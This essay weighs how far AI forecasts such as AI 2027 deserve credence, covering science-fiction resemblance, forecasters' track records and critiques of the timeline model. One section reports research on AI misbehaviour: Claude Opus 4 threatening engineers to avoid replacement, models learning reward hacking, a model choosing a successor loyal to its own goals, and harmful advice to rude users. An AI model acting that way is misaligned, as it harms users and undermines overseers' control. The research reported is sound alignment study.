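The opposite mistake is to reject a claim because it sounds like fiction. People often make it when they argue about whether to work on AI's present harms or its possible future ones. Some dismiss the future harms as science fiction, and others reply that the present harms were once science fiction too. In Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition, says his nephew drew it, and wins. In 2022 an image from the program Midjourney won a blue ribbon at the Colorado State Fair. In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World", also from 1958,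 officials put a man under house arrest because a computer has predicted a murder. If appearing in a story ruled out a danger, it would also rule out automated art fraud and biased predictive policing.

But science fiction writers have also often written about faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity, and none of these looks close. A list of their successful predictions proves little unless the failures are counted too, and working out how often they are right requires checking the historical record.

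Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much such a record would count as evidence. The numbers here are invented. Suppose people have imagined 1,000 technologies, of which 100 will one day arrive, so that one picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of arriving. Suppose also that fiction writers have depicted 80 per cent of those 100 and 60 per cent of the other 900.

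| | Will arrive | Will not arrive | Total | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depicted in fiction | 80 | 540 | 620 | 12.9% |
| Not depicted | 20 | 360 | 380 | 5.3% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

In symbols, the first row is

P(arrives given depicted) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13

Learning that a technology has appeared in fiction therefore raises its chance from 10 to about 13 per cent. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates of depiction, which here is 80 to 60. If writers depicted both groups equally often, an appearance in fiction would not change the chance at all. For broad ideas the two rates are probably close to equal, since almost any machine you can describe in a sentence has appeared in some story.

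Resemblance to science fiction counts against a prediction only if writers depict a larger share of the technologies that never arrive than of those that do. If they depicted 60 per cent of the former and 40 per cent of the latter, an appearance in fiction would lower a technology's chance of arriving from 10 to about 7 per cent. Good-story bias gives some reason to expect this pattern for dramatic disasters, but a drop of that size is far from a refutation.

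Resemblance to science fiction would be stronger evidence for a prediction if the writers were more selective. If a group of writers depicted 80 per cent of coming technologies and only 10 per cent of the others, a technology's appearance in their work would raise the chance that it is coming to 47 per cent. We would need their full record, including failures, to know that they were this accurate. The calculation is unnecessary when we have better evidence. Physics, for example, gives us a direct reason to doubt faster-than-light travel.

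People who call a risk science fiction usually mean that they see no clear sign of it yet, and no route to it through things that scientists already understand. They may add that it depends on other inventions that exist only in stories, such as advanced nanotechnology. This objection is reasonable, and would be even if no novelist had written about the subject. To answer it, defenders of the prediction have to point to signs of the risk or describe a route to it. Old stories that came true don't help them much, though they do show that the objection can go out of date.

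### Origin, resemblance and style

Critics who call a prediction science fiction may be making one of three different complaints: that it came from a story, that it merely resembles one, or that someone has written it up like one.

The origin of an idea matters when the person who holds it has no other grounds for it. Yudkowsky's example is the Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*. Suppose someone expects brain implants to make people cold and uncompassionate because the Borg are like that. They have formed a stereotype without any real cases, so we should return to the estimate we had before they spoke. We shouldn't go lower, because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it. If they also have experimental results, we can ignore the Borg and judge the claim by those results.

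A mere resemblance to science fiction matters even less. Knight's story closely resembles the prize win of an image made with Midjourney, but anyone trying to predict in 2015 whether computers would soon paint well needed to know about computers and could have ignored the story.

Marcus's complaint about AI 2027 is mainly about style. He found it written like a thriller but "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and plenty of citations, in the manner of the novelist Michael Crichton. Another novelist, Ewan Morrison, helped him pick out the techniques. One is to change the subject. Where readers might expect to learn how an AI system called Agent-3 works, they learn that the president has been briefed on it. Another is to present a series of systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, each more impressive than the last, with little about how anyone would build them. In the story, Agent-2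 gets smarter every day because data centres full of its copies produce training data. Marcus objects that developers know how to produce and check such data for mathematics and code, but not for questions like what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a drone war.

Much of this criticism concerns content rather than style. If the story lacks a mechanism, a dull technical report with the same content would lack one too. Marcus also points out that only one of the three forecasts in the appendix on coding gives even a 50 per cent chance of superhuman coding by 2027. That is a good objection to the date, but it doesn't depend on how the story is written. The thriller style affects how convincing the story feels, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiments are a reason to discount that feeling. Once readers have done so, the style gives them no further reason to think the story false. The graphs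 and citations are a more serious problem because they may lead readers to mistake guesses for measurements.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't name Marcus in their reply to critics, but their defence of their method applies to his complaint. They say that writing a full story turns up overlooked questions and puts concrete predictions on record, so if critics also state their disagreements publicly, everyone can see years later who was right.

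AI 2027 also invited sceptics to bet. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the story's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than an older scenario by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, terms that the reply described as very generous to him. Offering bets is a fair answer to the charge that AI 2027 is only fiction, since novelists don't usually bet that their plots will come true, but it doesn't supply the mechanisms that Marcus found missing.

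### Stories that change the machines

Stories can also help bring about the future they describe, for instance by influencing investors and governments. In a footnote that a commenter quotes in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Science fiction could influence AI more directly. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes novels, film summaries and essays in which AI systems lie, seize power and resist being switched off. A model might learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave, and then do the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses this worry and cites some early support for it. When researchers trained a model on documents about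 reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the model began to do it.

The AI company Anthropic thinks something similar happened to one of its models. In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that they might replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that the company believed this behavior originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

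*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's evidence. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave the model email, other tools and a motive for blackmail. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, as if the test were the opening of a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same family, misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

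This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that bad stories caused the blackmail, because Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without them. They wrote only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users about ethical dilemmas, without any stories, also sharply reduced the misbehaviour.

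Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*, training four small models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, along with text about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text with about 1 per cent artificial documents added. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

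Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered an AI a good and a bad course of action. The researchers based one question on a passage of AI 2027 in which Agent-4 designs its successor. In that question, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Questions matched to the added documents | Other questions |
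|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 31 per cent suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. Adding more bad examples had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. After the usual further training in helpfulness and safety, the model with the extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The added documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction and plot summaries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

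OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, one on 230,000 of the bad ones, and one on neither, then trained all three on reasoning problems in mathematics and code. On the multiple-choice questions, good and bad documents still had opposite effects, but smaller ones. In conversations, both versions trained on the documents did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the versions carried out tasks on their own, their average results did not differ significantly. The researchers suggested that documents about AI misbehaviour, however they end, may make the subject more prominent to a model and so make good behaviour easier to learn later.

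Later training can also override what a model has learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the practice examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. If stories about hostile AI work in the same way, developers may be able to undo their influence with fairly little training, but the influence of Anthropic's improving stories might be just as easy to undo.

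A small number of stories can still matter if they come late in training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, the adviser reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the figure for rude users was 0.9 per cent.

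In related experiments, models picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful characters were more like the assistant that developers train a model to be. If the same is true of fictional machines, the Terminator may influence models less than Agent-4, which seems helpful while pursuing its own goals. This is a guess, because all the characters in the experiments were human. The 6,000 stories were also a far more concentrated influence than one website among billions of pages.

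Fiction about an AI outcome, then, may make that outcome slightly more likely, unlike fiction about antigravity. But this gives writers little reason to stop describing disasters. Tice and colleagues got much better results by adding examples of good behaviour than by removing text about AI, and many of those examples describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it.

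## How often have detailed technology forecasts come true?

Several people have scored old technology forecasts and found that some forecasters were right about half the time over thirty years or more, while others were hardly ever right. AI scenarios have a much shorter record, but the dates for many of the early predictions in AI 2027 have now passed, as have the dates for most of the predictions in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

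### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Kahn had already made his name as a nuclear strategist, and his biographer called the book the fundamental text of futurology.

In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts independently rate each forecast on the list from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent were. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, the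 use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Whether 45 per cent is a bad score depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers two readings. On the first, a great likelihood meant a chance of 65 per cent or more, so if they agreed with 90 of the estimates, they should have expected at least 58 innovations to arrive. On the second, they expected 90 to 95 innovations to arrive.

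Muehlhauser prefers the higher figure because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five in the odds, which means a probability between 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the main list of 100 was likelier than everything on the second, each item on the main list had to have a probability above 83 per cent. Kahn and Wiener would then have been far more overconfident than untrained people usually are on general knowledge questions.

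Muehlhauser also gives reasons for caution. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were, so we can't tell how hard the list was. Many items are vague, and the experts disagreed most over forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost anything could satisfy. Kahn and Wiener said that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to apply to the book's broad pictures of the world, not to a list of innovations with a date on it. Kahn and Wiener warned that such a picture might be improbable even when no other was more likely.

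At a success rate of 45 per cent, a story that needed three independent innovations from the list would come true only about 9 per cent of the time.

### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, had a small firm called Arb Research check how well past thinkers had predicted the future. Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply, which he takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, is to ask about past thinkers' track record. For the study he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because people remember them for entertaining stories rather than for accurate predictions.

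Arb's researchers left out the three writers' fiction and searched 475 files of their essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. They scored hundreds of predictions for correctness and difficulty. A prediction got the lowest difficulty score if everyone already knew it and the highest if the writer had no trend to go on. Most of the predictions were for at least thirty years ahead.

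About half of Asimov's predictions came true, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35 per cent of the time, and some of his successes were easy, such as predicting that nobody would invent time travel. He also contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it.

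Karnofsky thought this record mediocre but not hopeless. The three writers were mostly guessing, gave no probabilities and rarely explained their reasoning. He expected people who spend months on a forecast about AI to do better. He argued that even if these forecasters do only as well as Asimov, a claim about something so important deserves to be taken seriously if it has roughly even odds of being right.

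By contrast, the blogger Dan Luu examined the futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check, and found that all of them had poor records. For comparison, he then added several people with better records, most of them from the software industry.

| Forecaster | Share judged right | Who marked them |
|---|---|---|
| Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener | 45% | Albright's panel |
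| Isaac Asimov | about 50% | Arb Research |
| Arthur C. Clarke | about 50% | Arb Research |
| Robert Heinlein | about 35% | Arb Research |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Luu |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Luu |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | 10% | Luu |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Luu |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Luu |

### Why the marks differ so much

Kurzweil's supporters often say that 86 per cent of his predictions were correct. That figure comes from a count of 147 predictions, of which 115 were marked as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list of predictions that one article cited for this claim and found that 7 per cent were correct. Kurzweil's record did not change between the two counts, so nearly all of the difference must come from how the predictions were marked.

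Honest scorers can reach very different results from the same predictions. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 30 came true on time, 20 came true a few years late, 20 are too vague to judge and 30 are false. A strict scorer counts only the predictions that came true on time and reports 30 per cent. A scorer who accepts the late ones and drops the vague ones reports 50 out of 80, or about 63 per cent. A generous scorer who accepts the late ones and also counts the vague ones as true reports 70 per cent.

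The choice of predictions matters at least as much. Caplan got his perfect score by betting against other people's bold claims, usually by predicting that not much would change. That takes skill, but a different skill from foreseeing satellite television in 1967. Arb tried to account for this by scoring predictions for difficulty, though a marker who knows what happened may find it hard to judge how surprising a prediction once was. Luu couldn't give some futurists a percentage. For example, Alvin Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to score, and so were the dates in Bill Gates's.

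We also can't tell from the share of correct predictions whether someone was overconfident unless they said how sure they were. Kahn and Wiener gave some idea of their confidence, and they look badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they conveyed don't match how often the events happened. Asimov was also right about half the time, but we can't say whether that was more or less often than he expected. Karnofsky deliberately left confidence out of the exercise because he wanted to know whether people can make correct predictions that aren't obvious, not whether they can judge how reliable their predictions are.

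Luu was more interested in what separates good predictors from bad ones. The poor predictors tended to apply one big idea to everything, with only shallow knowledge of each subject, and seldom studied their past mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was accelerating progress. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, it was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the increase was slowing. The better predictors knew their field in detail and learned from their errors.

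This advice is sensible, and Luu notes that it largely agrees with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that famous futurists predict badly. Luu picked the good predictors from memory, choosing people already known for decent records, and admits that this could bias the comparison. If thousands of engineers make predictions, a few will have excellent records by luck, and people will remember those few.

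Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than their verdicts suggest. A record of one success in two is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast, but it doesn't come close to justifying 90 per cent confidence in it. The lower scores are a reason to check a forecaster's methods before giving their predictions even odds. By Luu's criteria, AI 2027 does fairly well because its authors know their subject and publish their mistakes, but less well because its whole plot depends on one big idea about accelerating progress.

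### The scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 predictions from the first three years using Arb's system.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
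| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(Spicer's own bottom row gives 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

The share of correct predictions fell with each year, and by 2024 almost a third were wrong. Two of Kokotajlo's best predictions were that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which was close, and that AI companies would by then have stopped building much bigger models each year. Two of his worst were that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 because chatbots had already found most of their users, and that the chip shortage would ease as the industry opened lots of new factories. Spicer found only seven new factories, none of which could make the most advanced chips.

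Spicer thought the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had if anything underestimated AI. This is an impressive result for a scenario written before most people had heard of language models, but the scoring was rough. Spicer spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were vague, such as one that hype would be building in 2022. When Spicer had an AI model without web access score the predictions for 2022 and 2023, its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

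Kokotajlo, who was knowledgeable about AI, wrote a detailed story about its future that got most of the next year right and a little under half of the third. Comparing this record with those of Asimov or Kahn and Wiener unfairly favors Kokotajlo, because their predictions looked much further ahead, with Asimov's averaging 36 years.

### Marking AI 2027

The people who wrote AI 2027 have done much of the checking of its predictions themselves. In February 2026, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and gave each measurable quantity a pace. A pace of 1 means the quantity moved as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 65 per cent of the story's, but it varied widely between quantities.

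In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a rise about a fifth as large. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, and spending on computing power was mostly on schedule. But AI had sped up software research much less than the authors expected, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start of 2025.

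The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, where the story did well. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75 per cent and the median is 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, even though this gave their own forecast a lower figure of between 58 and 66 per cent, because they care more about what AI can do than about how much hardware it uses.

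They judged most of the claims without numbers to be on track. As predicted, AI agents appeared in 2025, impressed people in demonstrations, and struggled to win ordinary users. One exception was the race between companies, in which the story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The leading American companies were actually within about two months of one another. Some of the successes also showed little forecasting skill. For example, they admitted that a passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

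Some other assessments have been more favourable, and some less. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was only about a month behind. The story was only five months old in August, so a one-month delay means a pace of about 83 per cent. That is faster than 65 per cent, but the delay would still grow if the pace stayed the same.

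The newsletter Second Thoughts complained that the 65 per cent figure mostly measured benchmark scores and data centres. The speedup of AI research, which drives the plot, had reached only 17 per cent of what the story predicted. One of AI 2027's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the story's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is making researchers faster.

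An independent tracker run by someone in Hamburg who works on AI in business follows 53 predictions from the story. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging", with some early signs, and 9 could not yet be tested. The first three groups make up 51 per cent of all the predictions, 61 per cent of those that could be tested, and 87 per cent of those with a clear verdict, which also leaves out the emerging ones. Readers therefore need to know which percentage someone is quoting.

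The person who runs the tracker noticed that predictions about risks were coming true sooner than predictions about abilities. For example, an AI system in the story becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027, but in reality Anthropic reported about a year earlier that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software.

By August 2026 the authors had graded their predictions again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. Part of the improvement may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. They thought the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The section on the middle of the year was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them large amounts of computing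 power, and nothing like that seems to have happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

In both of his scenarios, Kokotajlo has predicted the technology well, and the reactions of governments and the public less well. This matters because both endings of AI 2027 depend on a political decision.

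### The model behind the date

A forecast can match events for a while even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. The story's 2027 date came partly from a computer model that estimated when companies would have a superhuman coder like the one OpenBrain builds. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The simpler version of the forecasting model starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. At the start of 2025, the best AI models had a horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, and the horizon was doubling every few months. The forecasters extended this trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman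 coder would need.

They gave a large share of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + ... = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, regardless of the starting horizon or the target. A Reddit user tested this by running the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Since such a large change in the model's main piece of evidence hardly affected the most likely date, that date comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

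titotal then fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past almost equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique also found that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than one of the forecasters himself believed. And a graph that the authors had shared to illustrate the forecast did not come from the model at all.

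*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepted several of these points and attributed much of the model's mismatch with past data to a bug. Titotal and another critic each received $500 from the forecasters. Fixing the errors and making some other improvements moved the median date with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

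They stood by the accelerating curve and thought they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have no upper limit on its time horizon, and that the horizon can only become unlimited if growth speeds up. They also thought that a project of a thousand years requires much the same skills as one of two thousand. These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't support 10 per cent per doubling over, say, 3 per cent. The forecast date depends heavily on that number.

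The larger disagreement was over whether people should base life decisions on such a model. titotal thought they shouldn't. The forecasters replied that people have to make those decisions anyway. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on how soon AI will change the profession, even if they never write down a probability. The forecasters thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by a third party, praised the technical criticism but argued that titotal was much too confident about the philosophical conclusion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

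A rough model is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, as titotal's own work shows. But the distributions and simulations in the original presentation made the date look much better supported than it was. If correcting a few errors can move the median by more than two years, readers should have treated the date as a guess with wide margins.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI 2027 team has changed its dates repeatedly, both before and after the story came out. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the story. Other team members had even later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

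The later estimates are for several different milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for all of AI research.

| Date of estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Runaway AI progress | Kokotajlo's median is 2027 |
| April 2025 | Runaway AI progress | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
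| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think 2027 likely |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave several reasons for the earlier date. METR had published better measurements, new models had kept to the faster trend, and one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. He based that last change on judgement rather than measurement, and much of the forecast still comes from intuition.

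The November revision was more dramatic. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that a combined score from many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI itself. It concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

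Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. This put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on the measure that matters most to its plot. In February, reality had seemed further behind the scenario on that measure than on any other. The result surprised the researchers, because less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance of under 4 per cent that a speedup that large would happen by November.

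The new estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If the same 80 per cent is applied to METR's wider range, the speedup due to AI could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.5, and the low end would mean that nothing unusual is happening yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the news should lead people to forecast earlier dates, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought that others were only now absorbing things the AI companies had been saying for months.

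Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence comes in, so a revision isn't necessarily the admission of failure that critics sometimes take it to be. These revisions have also gone in both directions, unlike Kurzweil's date for unlimited life expectancy, which by Luu's account has moved later by more than a year for every year that passes. But the dates have moved about two years later and then earlier again within eighteen months, so readers should expect the latest date to move by a similar amount.

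The return to 2027 does not show that the original model was sound, because the errors titotal found were real and the new estimate relies on evidence that nobody had in 2025. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the scenario's date will have been right partly by luck.

### Other forecasts of AI progress

AI 2027 looks better compared with some forecasters than with others. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on how AI would develop during the year. Most had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

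| Question | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
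| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters made some of the same errors as AI 2027. Both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved, and a bigger rise in public concern about AI than occurred. The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because the question gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

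They did less well on risks. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during the year, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people with little training.

Over a longer period, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve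 a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The heads of AI companies were also fairly accurate, if their six-month predictions are given six to eighteen months to come true. Twentieth-century futurists, who usually expected technology to arrive too soon, had nearly the opposite record. A reader who discounted AI 2027 because most bold forecasts fail would have been less accurate about 2026 than one who accepted it as written.

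But Todd's questions were mostly about what AI can do and how much money it makes. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment and economic growth so far. Eighteen months is also a short time, and if progress slows in 2027, the cautious forecasters will look better.

### Predictions that nobody can mark yet

Nearly all the predictions scored so far extend trends that already existed when the forecasters wrote. Benchmark scores were rising, companies were earning more, and training runs were getting larger. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 feels more speculative to him than his 2021 scenario did, because it follows familiar trends for about two years and then has AI begin to drive its own development, which has no precedent.

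Early accuracy in a forecast should raise a reader's credence in the later part only if people who doubt the later part expected something different. Suppose a reader gives a 10 per cent chance to AI 2027's general view of AI progress and 90 per cent to a slower view. Suppose also that what has happened in coding had a 60 per cent chance under the first view and a 20 per cent chance under the slower one. The evidence is then three times as likely under the first view, so the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and the reader's credence rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If the chance had been 60 per cent under both views, the reader's credence would have stayed at 10 per cent.

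Short-term results often can't show which long-term forecast is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected them later, with no statistically significant difference. The two groups disagreed about the next twenty years, but one year of results could not settle that disagreement. Similarly, titotal's two curves match for past years but diverge completely by 2030, so past data can't show which one is right.

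The difficulty is worse for the question of extinction. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which humanity survives. They share every event until the committee votes on whether to slow down, so nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 can be evidence for one ending over the other, however well the story has predicted revenue and coding. To choose between them, a reader needs evidence about whether developers can control the aims of very capable systems and how governments behave in a race.

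Some of the later steps can be checked fairly soon. By the end of 2027 it should be reasonably clear whether any company has a superhuman AI researcher, even if people argue over the definition. Superintelligence may take longer to confirm, but people would still be alive to judge whether it had arrived.

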